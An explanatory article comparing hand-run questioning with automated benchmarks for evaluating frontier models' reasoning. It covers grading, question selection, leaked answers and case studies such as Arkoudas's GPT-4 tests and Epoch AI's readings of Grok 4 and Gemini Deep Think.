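# Testing a frontier model's reasoning by hand-run questioning and by automated benchmarks

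## What the two kinds of evaluation do

To evaluate an AI model's reasoning, someone gives the model problems and uses its answers to judge how well it reasons. There are two main ways to do this. In a hand-run evaluation, a person poses the questions, judges the answers, or does both. In an automated pipeline, a program sends the model a fixed set of questions, scores the replies and reports a number.

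Frontier models are the most capable large language models at a given date. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text to continue whatever text they receive. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it draws one at random, favouring the likelier ones, then repeats the process with that token added. Any single reply is therefore one of many the model could have produced. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from an AI company, gives this random drawing, called sampling, as the ordinary reason the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the likeliest token, answers from commercial services still vary between attempts,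 because the arithmetic shifts very slightly with the number of other requests the server is handling.

A frontier model usually writes out some working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. If the question asks for a proof, the model also writes one in its answer. This proof is separate from the trace and tidier, though people often talk about the two as if they were one.

A benchmark is a ready-made test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines one as a task and a metric that together stand in for some ability. In the well-known GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the one on file, called the reference answer. The grader, which marks each reply right or wrong, can be a person, a simple rule in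 a program, or a second language model.

### The steps both methods share

Every such test follows the same four steps, but who or what carries them out varies. The table separates two kinds of hand-run evaluation because an afternoon of questioning in a chat window has little in common with a panel of experts using a marking scheme.

| Step | Automated pipeline | Informal hand-run session | Formal expert grading |
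|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the questions | The benchmark's authors, well in advance | The questioner, often on the spot | Experts, in advance, with a worked solution for each |
| Run the model | A program, with the same instructions every time | The questioner, typing | Usually a program, with fixed instructions |
| Judge each answer | A rule or a language model, using the reference answer | The questioner, from their own knowledge | One or more experts, using a written marking scheme |
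| Combine the judgements | The program, into an average | The questioner, into an overall impression | The organisers, into total or average marks |

A pipeline needs few parts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the institute's testing software, builds one from three: a dataset, in which each entry pairs a question with a target; a "solver", which gets a reply from the model; and a "scorer", which grades the reply. In the tutorial's mathematics example, the instructions tell the model to put its answer on a last line that starts with the word "ANSWER". The scorer compares only that line with the target, so nothing the model wrote above it affects the score.

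In an informal session, the questioner fills all these roles at once. A physicist might ask about a problem from her own research, read the reply, ask about any step that looks weak, and then try a variant of the problem. Each question depends on the last answer, so there is no fixed question set, and the result is more often a written description than a score.

Formal expert grading resembles exam marking. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed careful human marks before they could test language models as graders. They took 14 high-school problems, each with a reference solution and a rubric that sets how many points each part of a solution earns. Experts used the rubrics to mark 224 students' answers, then followed the same procedure for 224 solutions written by language models. A second evaluator marked 50 of the students' answers again, blind, so the team could see how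 closely two people using the same rubric would agree.

### One question through both methods

Take a small problem: find the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, and prove the result. Suppose a model replies with this.

> 1 = 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. These are the squares of 1, 2, 3 and 4. So the sum of the first 100 odd numbers is 100² = 10,000.

The answer is correct. A program that compares final answers finds 10,000 in the reply and 10,000 on file, and gives full marks.

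A person who grades the proof, however, sees that it checks four cases and then jumps to the hundredth. Nothing in the reply rules out the pattern breaking at the fifth case or the fiftieth. Some patterns do break. For example, when points on a circle are all joined to each other by straight lines, the largest possible numbers of regions inside for one to five points are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which looks like doubling, but the largest number for six points is 31. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, call this flaw "inductive overgeneralization", where the model infers a universal rule from a few cases, without proof, and the rule happens to be true. A rubric that puts most of its points on the general argument would give this reply only a point or two for spotting the right pattern.

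A valid proof is hardly longer.

> The nth odd number is 2n − 1, which equals n² − (n − 1)². Adding these differences for n = 1 to 100 cancels everything except 100² − 0² = 10,000.

The cancelling covers all 100 terms, so the pattern cannot fail partway. Another proof pairs the numbers from the two ends, 1 with 199, 3 with 197 and so on, to make 50 pairs that each add up to 200. An expert would give full marks to either proof. The program does too, but it also gave full marks to the guess, so its scores do not distinguish the three replies.

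The program can also give a lower score than a person would. If a reply sets up the pairs correctly but ends with 50 × 200 = 1,000, the program gives it no credit. A person with a rubric would probably take off a point for the arithmetic error and give credit for the rest.

### The right answer and sound reasoning

Whether a model got the right answer and whether it reasoned soundly are separate questions, and a test that settles one may not settle the other. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) uses the term "validity" for sound reasoning. A line of reasoning is valid if each step is correct by the rules of its subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

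Graders can make mistakes on either question. They make a false rejection when they mark a correct answer wrong, and a false acceptance when they mark a wrong answer right or pass a solution whose reasoning fails. Whether the program's full score for the guessed pattern was a false acceptance depends on what the score is for. The score is accurate as a record of correct final answers, but it is a mistake to read it as evidence that the model can prove things. People routinely read scores that way because many benchmarks have "reasoning" in their name or description.

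Soundness is also less clear-cut than a final numerical answer. The proof above doesn't explain why the nth odd number is 2n − 1. Most mathematicians would accept that, but a schoolteacher might want a line about it. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of ways to judge such texts, calls a step coherent if the earlier steps supply everything it relies on. The survey treats coherence as more subjective than its other criteria, and notes that two research groups disagreed on whether a statement as trivial as "a part of something is present in that something" has to appear. One remedy is to write down the standard beforehand. For example, one rubric in *QEDBENCH* (2026), which deals with university-level proofs, allows a step to stay implicit if a specialist in the field would find it trivial.

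A valid trace may still not be faithful. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful if it reflects what the model actually relied on to reach its answer. The sum of the first 100 odd numbers is a textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce 10,000 from its training text and then write a flawless proof that played no part in finding it. Even careful marking of the proof cannot show whether this happened. Nwadike and colleagues suggest altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the final answer changes. Most evaluations, whether run by hand or by machine, do not try to test faithfulness.

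### Mixed cases

Real tests are seldom purely hand-run or purely automated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, defines an automated evaluation as one with no direct human judgement of correctness "for individual test items". People still decide what to measure, choose the questions, settle the reference answers and write the scoring rule. In the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the most common source of questions was the benchmark's own authors, who wrote new ones by hand.

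People choose even the wording around a benchmark question. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public programs for GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of 198 questions. All four use the same questions and answer options, but each adds different instructions. After the program has run, evaluators should also check the automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, according to the same international guidance.

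Hand-run tests also use methods from automated benchmarks. Mao and colleagues fixed the problems and rubrics before any marking began, so human judgement affected individual answers only during marking. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of algebra problems, asks models for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Mathematicians also read and graded the ordinary-language proofs that the models wrote along the way.

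The same questions can move from one method to the other. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues discuss GDPval as an example in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. OpenAI designed this set of long tasks for experts to grade by hand, but the results that circulate often come from a version called GDPval-AA, in which a language model does the grading. A reader who sees "a GDPval score" therefore can't be sure who judged the work. For any test, it is safer to ask which steps a person performed and which a program performed than to ask which of the two kinds it belongs to.

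### Coverage, reproducibility and evaluator bias

Three properties decide how much a result from either method is worth.

Coverage is how well the questions represent the whole ability the test is meant to measure. The questions in any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of possible ones, as Bean and colleagues note. Deveci and Ataman (2025) give an idea of that set's size in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, which sorts 52 benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into seven types, including mathematics, programming, commonsense and logic, and reasoning about images. The odd-numbers problem tests a small part of one type. A pipeline can run thousands of questions, but only ones a machine can score, and the international guidance warns that automating can lead evaluators to favour whatever is easy to score that way. A person can ask about anything but has time for only a few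 questions. The evidence on how well both methods work also has limited coverage, because most of it comes from mathematics and physics, where graders can check answers and proofs, and it may not carry over to legal argument or medical diagnosis.

An evaluation is reproducible if someone else who follows the same procedure with the same model would get the same result. The result may differ because the model writes a different reply or because the same reply gets a different mark. A rule that compares two numbers always gives the same text the same mark, but a tired examiner or a language model may not. Informal sessions are also harder to reproduce because the evaluator improvises the questions. Good records help with all these problems. If the evaluator keeps the full text of every question and reply, along with the model version and settings, others can at least mark the original replies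 again, even if the model now replies differently.

Evaluator bias is a consistent lean in the questions or the marks that is unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. An admirer of a model may read a gap in its proof charitably, and a sceptic may look for trick questions. Programs also have biases, which come from the people who wrote their rules. For example, a scorer that accepts "10000" and rejects "10,000" marks down every model that writes the comma. Bias differs from ordinary inconsistency, where a grader is a little harsh on one answer and a little generous on the next. Averaging over more answers reduces the error from inconsistency, but not the error from a bias like the comma rule.

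## Choosing the questions: coverage, difficulty and leaked answers

Whether a test score describes a model's reasoning beyond the test depends on how the tester chose the questions. A person questioning a model by hand chooses them very differently from a team building a benchmark.

### Questions a person picks

A person questioning a model by hand can directly test a suspected weakness. Many people suspect that models recognise famous puzzles and repeat the usual answer, ignoring the details. In *Claude Fable 5*, the blogger 3h4x (2026) tested this by rewriting several puzzles so that the usual answer is wrong. In the original bat-and-ball puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. In the altered version the bat simply costs $1.00, so the ball costs 10 cents, and a model that replies "5 cents" has given the answer to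 the original puzzle.

The same post alters the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to show a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching normally wins the car two times in three, because the host knows where the car is and avoids it. In the altered version, the host opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to show a goat. The contestant picks the car one time in three, and the host then always shows a goat. The contestant picks a goat two times in three, but the host then shows the other goat only half the time, so this case also occurs one time in three. The two cases are equally likely, so switching no longer helps.

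A person can also draw questions from unpublished work, which a public question set doesn't contain. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from inside Epoch AI. None of them met the organisation's standard for an employee, although two top its own index of general capability. A person can make up a question on the spot too, so the model cannot have seen that exact question in training.

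Hand-run questioning has limited coverage, since one session allows perhaps a few dozen questions, all in subjects the questioner knows well. Once questioners find a failure, they also tend to keep asking similar questions. A single failure is good evidence that the model can get that kind of question wrong, but poor evidence of how often it does.

Selective reporting makes this worse. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 40 questions and it answers 36 correctly, or 90%. Because the failures are more interesting, the write-up shows all 4 of them and only 2 correct answers for contrast. A reader who judges by the printed examples sees 2 correct answers out of 6, or 33%.

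Every transcript in that write-up is genuine, and someone who repeats the six questions may well get the same six results. The distortion comes entirely from the 34 questions that the evaluator left out. An admirer of the model could publish six successes and no failures from the same session. The evaluator can easily fix this by stating how many questions the session included and how many the model failed, and by publishing all 40 transcripts. Writing the list of questions beforehand is better still, because the evaluator then can't drop any unnoticed.

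If the evaluator chose the 40 questions because the model seemed likely to get them wrong, 90% is the model's success rate on suspected weak spots, and its rate on ordinary questions in the same subject is probably higher.

### What benchmark authors choose from

A pipeline includes every question in the average, so nobody can drop the dull ones afterwards. The designers chose the questions when they built the benchmark. Whether their choices support the claims people make from the score is a matter of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how far a score is evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure.

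Bean and colleagues examined this in their review of 445 benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out most of these, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A main reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. Two reviewers independently covered 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

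| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Takes questions only from datasets that were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Takes some questions that way, along with other methods | 27.0% |
| Draws at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Reuses questions from an earlier benchmark | 42.6% |
| Offers evidence that it measures what it claims to | 53.4% |
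| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The first row makes the field look better than it is, because nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, with many possible meanings or no clear one. "Reasoning", the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks, is very likely to be contested in this way.

Using whatever questions are at hand can skew a test's results in ways the score doesn't show. In their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American high-school math contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do on the same problems with large, awkward numbers, and adding more AIME questions won't fix that. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it is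 a better guide to the older academic benchmarks than to the newest ones.

### Keeping only what the models fail

Current models score so highly on many question sets that the results no longer show which model is better. Benchmark designers respond by testing candidate questions on the best models and keeping the ones they get wrong.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight and have a proof of at most eight pages. Between 23 and 30 April 2026, the contributors tried their own problems on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, under an arrangement that kept the companies from storing the text. The organisers then dropped two problems.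 A model had immediately reduced one to a known result. For the other, a model found a reference from which the result followed quickly, and the problem's author asked to withdraw it. The models solved none of the ten problems that went into the final test.

The screened models score zero out of ten because the organisers kept only problems those models could not do, so the score doesn't show how often they fail on research mathematics. For other systems, the score is a success rate on problems that the April models could not do. When the organisers ran the real test a month later, at least one of four systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Contributors could only offer problems that people had already solved, with short proofs, which is another reason the result doesn't mean that AI can do 70% of research mathematics.

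Screening could have lowered that score by at most five percentage points. If the two dropped problems had stayed in and some system had solved both, the score would have been nine out of twelve, or 75%, instead of seven out of ten. Screening could have a larger effect on comparisons between systems. The contributors did not screen with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems in the final test, because it was not available without data storage. If they had, they would have dropped every problem it could solve in April, which would have made it look worse beside a system they had not screened with.

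Screening for difficulty also lets through broken questions, because good models reliably "fail" them. In August 2025 MathArena, a testing platform run by researchers in Zurich and Sofia, built a set called Apex from contest problems that four leading models had each failed on all four attempts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the set still had 24 questions at a late stage, and that closer checking found flaws in half of them. The 12 sound problems can also mislead, since some got in by luck. A model that solves a problem one time in four will still fail four attempts in a row about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Its score on such problems will tend to rise when someone reruns the test, even if the model hasn't changed.

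### Trick questions frozen into a benchmark

SimpleBench began as one person's collection of questions that people find easy and models got wrong. Its author, Philip of the channel AI Explained, kept the questions private and had specialists check them. Some are about space and time, some are about social situations, and some are trick questions. In one sample question, reprinted by the AI software company Weights & Biases, a 5-metre rope ties a man's hands to a pipe 6 metres from a button on a door handle. He can press the button by stretching out a leg, since the rope holds only his hands, but someone who only compares the two lengths would conclude that he can't.

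The question set began as hand-run probing but now runs through an ordinary automated pipeline. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it now has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and the reported score is the average over five runs.

SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7% is imprecise because it comes from only nine people. Before the team measured human performance, an early version of the project's web page, *Simple Bench*, put it at 90% or more. Each of the nine answered 25 questions drawn at random, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's summary of the benchmark. That makes 225 answers, or roughly one per question. If all 225 were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, and differences among the nine people widen it further.

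Models have since caught up. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the SimpleBench leaderboard with 76.4%, and Claude Fable later reached 81.9%. On 8 September 2026 Tabbit recorded Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% on the leaderboard, both above the human figure. The heading on SimpleBench's page used to state that everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" frontier models, but the team has since crossed out those two words. Given the margin of error on the human figure, we can conclude only that the top models are about level with the nine people tested.

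The early gap between people and models came partly from the choice of questions. If someone keeps the questions that people get right and models get wrong, people will do better than models on that test, whatever the two can do elsewhere. Later scores can instead miss models' weaknesses, because the questions are based on what the models of 2024 got wrong. A high score shows that newer models have overcome those particular problems, but it can't reveal a weakness that the author had no reason to look for at the time. A person questioning a model today can look for such weaknesses and change their approach as the model improves.

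### Questions from newly published papers

Replacing the questions regularly is another way to keep a benchmark difficult. Dekoninck and colleagues do this with ArXivMath, a MathArena benchmark that takes its questions from recent mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv. Since August 2026 they have made each edition in four stages, using the language model GPT-6 Astra for the first three.

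1. The model reads the abstract of each recent paper and decides whether the paper contains a suitable problem. This cheaply removes about 95% of them.
2. For each paper that is left, the model reads the full text and writes one question, with its answer and the passages that support it. A reader must be able to solve the question without the paper. The model favours open questions that the paper has settled, and it can reject the paper if it finds nothing suitable.
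3. In a separate pass, the model checks the question against the passages. It looks at whether they support the answer, whether the answer is unique and new, and whether the wording gives it away.
4. A person reviews each surviving question and corrects it where necessary.

An edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes a reviewer one day. The team publishes one every month if it has the money (it skipped July 2026 because it didn't) and retires each after three months.

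This is far cheaper than asking experts to write research-level questions, and the questions are meaningfully hard. Of the 57 in the August edition, 25 came from papers that had resolved an open problem. But the method can use only results that can be stated as a single checkable answer, which excludes most of what mathematicians prove. The mix of subjects also depends on which papers pass the filters. Geometry and topology supplied about 31% of the questions from August to October.

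A benchmark written by a language model might also favour that model or its relatives. To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues had three models from different companies each write 65 questions from the same month's papers, then gave all three sets to the same four models. In this trial, the choice of question writer affected the four models' scores but not their ranking. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scored 76% on the questions GPT-6.1 Sol wrote but only 52% on its own. No person reviewed the questions, so faulty ones may explain some of the difference.

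The team compared ArXivMath with FrontierMath, a private benchmark of problems written by human experts. Across 28 models tested on both ArXivMath and Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that they lie exactly on a straight line. This is good evidence that machine-written questions don't distort the results. The $100 edition will show roughly which models are strong at hard mathematics with short answers, much as the expert-written benchmark does.

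The correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores, and would still be 0.95 if every model's ArXivMath result were 30 points lower. It could also be that high if the questions favoured one or two of the 28 models, or put two closely matched models in the wrong order. And it doesn't show that either benchmark measures mathematical reasoning rather than something else that strong models have in common.

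That last gap matters because high correlations between benchmarks are common. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings from benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings from two benchmarks of the same capability, because a generally better model does better on nearly everything. In a further comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. ArXivMath and FrontierMath share both a subject and a format, since both mark only a final answer. They could agree perfectly and both fail to measure the same thing, such as whether a model can prove its answer.

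### Leaked answers

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall answers it was supposed to work out. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train models on huge collections of web text, and any popular benchmark is on the web, along with discussions of its answers. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower version of the problem, in which a whole field works on improving its scores on one benchmark and ends up favouring techniques that suit that benchmark.

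Leaked answers can raise scores substantially. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of physics questions from public sources and 26% of newly generated ones. Part of that gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer models have seen more text, and the public questions have had longer to spread.

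Fresh questions are the most direct remedy for leaked answers. ArXivMath depends on them, and because its source papers are public, the team also cuts off the models' internet access during the test. A given model's results on editions from before its release have nearly always been consistent with its results on later ones, which suggests that the monthly renewal works. Outsiders can read every question and reply, but they can't trust a new model's results on an old edition, because the questions have been public for months. They have to use a new edition with different questions, and the August change of method deliberately made the questions harder, so a score of 60% in spring and a score of 60% in autumn are not equally good results.

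Keeping the questions private lets the owner use the same ones for years, so scores from different dates are comparable. But outsiders then can't look for errors, judge the coverage or notice if half the questions are variations on one idea. Private questions can also still leak, since testing a commercial model means sending it the questions, which is why First Proof insisted on no data storage during screening. After the test, First Proof published the problems, the human proofs and all the AI solutions together. This lets outsiders check that round thoroughly, but the ten problems are no use for testing later models that may have trained on them.

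A third approach is to alter known questions, as 3h4x did. This is the easiest remedy to check, because anyone can compare the two versions and confirm the new answer. The result is harder to interpret, because an alteration can change a question's difficulty as well as its familiarity, and a lower score may reflect either. The bat-and-ball alteration avoids this problem because the new version is plainly easier, so a model that solves the original and fails the new one was probably reciting. Changing only the numbers does less to prevent recitation, as Fodor argues, because a model can learn the form of a question as well as its numbers. If a program generates new numbers for every run, two teams will also be giving slightly different tests unless they publish the numbers they used.

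A hand-run session provides fresh questions without extra work, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to publish them afterwards. Others can check her account of the session only if she publishes the full transcripts, as the 40-question example calls for, but she then needs new questions for the next model.

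## Questioning a model by hand, with follow-up questions

In an automated benchmark, a model normally gets each question once. A person can ask follow-up questions, and good ones distinguish between the possible explanations for an answer. A model that answers correctly may have used a sound method, recalled the answer from its training text, or made a lucky guess. If the answer is wrong, the model may have reasoned badly or misread the question.

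### A short session

In this invented example, an evaluator tells the model that a frog at the bottom of an 11-metre well climbs 3 metres every day and slips back 2 metres every night. The evaluator asks on which day the frog gets out. The model replies only "day 9". This is correct, because after eight nights the frog is 8 metres up, and on the ninth day it climbs the last 3.

The evaluator asks why, and the model gives that explanation. This makes a blind guess less likely, but books print this old puzzle with both the answer and the explanation, so the model may have recalled both. Asking why can also reveal a misreading. If the first answer had been day 4, the explanation might have shown that the model had overlooked the nightly slip.

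Next she changes one condition, so that the frog slips back only 1 metre a night.

| How the model might get its answer | First question | Changed question |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the frog's climbs and slips | 9 | 5 |
| Repeats an answer it remembers | 9 | 9 |
| Subtracts the nightly slip from the depth | 9 | 10 |
| Divides the depth by the daily gain and rounds up | 11 | 6 |

Three of these methods give the right answer to the first question, but only one gives the right answer to both questions. The model replies "day 5", which is evidence that it used neither recall nor the subtraction shortcut.

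Then she offers a wrong objection, that the frog now gains 2 metres a day, so it needs five and a half days and gets out on day 6. The model still answers day 5, explaining that the frog doesn't slip back once it is out. A model that had reached 5 by luck would not have had this reason to give.

She also claims that the answer is always the depth minus the nightly slip, and asks for a counterexample with a different depth. The model suggests a 10-metre well with a 4-metre climb and a 2-metre slip. The rule gives day 8, but the frog gets out on day 4. Remembering a solution helps little here, because the model has to construct a case and test a general claim against it.

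Finally, she asks the changed question ten more times, each in a new conversation so the model can't see what she wrote earlier. It answers 5 nine times and 6 once. The first 5 was therefore not a fluke and did not depend on hints from the conversation, though the model sometimes makes mistakes. The best explanation is now that the model uses a sound method, at least for this kind of puzzle.

Changing a condition takes more care than it seems to. One common variation adds a remark that shouldn't affect the answer, to see if the model ignores it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a retest of this idea on 2026 models, leaves out several such remarks because they are ambiguous. One is that some of a basketball player's 3-point baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers". A model that lowers the player's total after reading this may have noticed an implication that the question's writer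 missed.

### Early tests of GPT-4

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, based on their early access to GPT-4. The host of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* describes how the team probed the model in new ways to learn about the nature of its intelligence. The exploration was open-ended, with no set number of questions, and the paper's title gives its conclusion. Outsiders could not question the same early version, so they had to rely on the examples the team chose to print.

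Five months later Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, came to the opposite conclusion. He tested the model on 21 simple problems in arithmetic, logic, common sense and other areas. He made up most of them and altered the rest so the model would be less likely to recognise them. In his view, reasoning means deriving an answer for the right reasons, so a tester has to ask for explanations and see how the model responds when someone points out an error. GPT-4 solved none of the 21, and he judged it "utterly incapable of reasoning".

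In one exchange, Arkoudas asked GPT-4 for an example in which every P is a Q, but something is a P and not a Q. No such example can exist. GPT-4 gave even numbers as P, positive numbers as Q and −2 as the thing, while noting that some even numbers are negative. He asked why every P was a Q in this example. After an apology and two more attempts, the model conceded that there might not be an example. When he asked for a proof one way or the other, it gave a "proof" that one does exist. The follow-up questions make it hard to put the first error down to carelessness, because the model returned to a claim it had just conceded might be false. Someone who saw only the first reply could still have accepted that explanation.

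In *LLMs can't reason?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, a linguist broadly agreed with Arkoudas on the basis of much more limited experiments. A commenter objected that Arkoudas's paper ignored known ways of getting better answers, such as asking several times and taking the most common reply. This is a good objection to the word "incapable", because the 21 failures show that GPT-4 made elementary errors and persisted in them, but not that it would fail on other problems or with other instructions. Arkoudas also wrote that if a person made such errors, he would suspect memorisation or cheating behind any impeccable reasoning elsewhere, which would mean that hardly any success could count against his verdict.

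*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) describes a more orderly hand-run test from the same summer, with almost no follow-up questions. Davis and Aaronson wrote 105 original science and mathematics problems before any testing, then gave them to GPT-4 with one of two add-ons, a calculation service or a tool for running Python code. They started a fresh conversation for nearly every problem and read every reply in full.

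Davis and Aaronson put both systems at about the level of a middling undergraduate. The systems did best on problems that needed a single formula and often failed on problems that a person would solve by picturing the scene. On eight questions about what an astronaut on the moon sees during an eclipse, one system got two right and the other got three. Davis and Aaronson called the scores "meaningless" because their choice of problems was arbitrary, and they put more weight on the patterns in the errors.

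The explanations also revealed several yes-or-no questions on which a system gave the right answer with wrong reasoning. But Davis and Aaronson warned that a model's explanation may have nothing to do with how it got the answer. They worried less about this for the numerical problems, where a correct calculation is nearly always the only way to get the right number. A correct answer with a sound explanation is therefore weaker evidence of good reasoning on a yes-or-no question than on a numerical one.

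Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same problems to a newer OpenAI model.

| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha (2023) | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter (2023) | o1-preview (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical, with arbitrary details | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 that need no calculation (guessing would give 22.6) | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| 20 numerical, of more natural interest | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |
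| All 105 | 53.25 | 58 | 90 |

The new model still often failed problems that involve spatial reasoning. Davis said that some of the improvement could be recall, since the questions and answers had been online for a year, and suggested asking versions with changed conditions. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* similarly reports that the same model solved every text puzzle from the journalist's earlier articles, and that he found it hard to write new ones it couldn't solve.

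In June 2025 Davis tested three versions of ChatGPT on 20 problems, most of them new. The best version scored about 83%. Davis, who calls himself a notorious AI sceptic, concluded in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (2025) that it would now take a lot of work to collect many problems of this kind that the model gets wrong.

All three versions still failed a satellite problem from one of Davis's earlier sets. Solving it requires distinguishing between a satellite being directly above a point at 40 degrees north and the satellite crossing the flat plane that contains that circle of latitude. With the original wording, all three models took both parts of the question to be about the point directly below the satellite. When Davis added a sentence giving the size of the orbit, all three took both parts to be about the plane. The small change in wording led them to misread the question in a different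 way.

Follow-up questions also changed one of the scores. The version called o3 stated part of one proof without proving it, then proved it when Davis asked. It misread another problem, then solved it once he clarified a slightly ambiguous phrase. It scored 68% without credit for those two problems and 78% with it, while another version scored 65% on the same test. This comparison of single replies with conversation is small, but it shows that the rules for follow-ups can matter as much as the difference between two models.

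### Epoch AI's close readings

In 2025 Epoch AI published two evaluations that combined benchmark scores with close reading of particular solutions. The developers paid for the work, and Epoch AI kept editorial control.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 88% across three high-school math contests, against 85% for the previous best models. After examining the solutions, Epoch AI concluded that the gain came from the model being more reliable at long calculations, but not more inventive. For example, one contest problem asks for the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The official solution solves the problem for triangles, then rectangles, then the hexagon. Grok 4 put the shape on a coordinate grid and worked through a quadruple integral.

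Epoch AI also repeatedly asked Grok 4 a grade-school question about how many trucks, each able to carry 2,000 pounds, are needed to move 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each in one trip. The total weight is 6,000 pounds, which suggests three trucks, but each truck can hold only 26 whole flagstones, so the answer is four. Grok 4 answered correctly all ten times through its programming interface but only about half the time in the web app. Asking the question only once in either place would not have revealed this difference.

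Two mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, then tried Grok 4 on work closer to their own. Its literature searches impressed both of them and sometimes found obscure but relevant references. Its proofs were less reliable, and even when Naskręcki pressed for a justification, the reasoning was often "full of gaps".

The second evaluation, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, tested a Google model that outsiders could use only through an app. Four evaluators therefore had to enter all 350 FrontierMath questions by hand, with fixed instructions and no follow-ups. The model scored 29% on the three easier levels and 10% on the hardest, both records at the time. These scores include nine correct answers that the evaluators found by reading the replies. The scoring program would have missed them because the model had not followed the requested format.

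The model's replies to one problem, a variant of a public FrontierMath sample, show how it got its correct answers. Sometimes it used a published formula but attributed it to the wrong paper. When the evaluators questioned the attribution, it named the right paper but gave the wrong journal and links that didn't work. At other times it calculated a few small cases and extrapolated from them, the same flaw as in its earlier guess about odd numbers.

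Close reading mattered most on an Olympiad problem that asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of ten tries, but its strategy never worked because it fails if the monsters in two neighbouring columns are diagonally next to each other. A program that compares final answers would have scored the model at 40% on a problem it never solved. The problem had been public since 2024, so a correct solution might have come from memory, but a failure was still informative because having seen the problem could only have helped.

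Two mathematicians also questioned Google's model. Paata Ivanisvili gave it eight problems from his own research, often in long exchanges, and in six cases it cited papers that did not exist or did not contain the results it claimed. Dan Romik asked it to look for errors in his graduate textbook. Many of the errors it reported were not real, but it did find a logical error in the commentary on a proof. A mathematician who wants to use the model needs to know about both its unreliable citations and its mixed record at finding errors, and could not infer either from its score of 29%.

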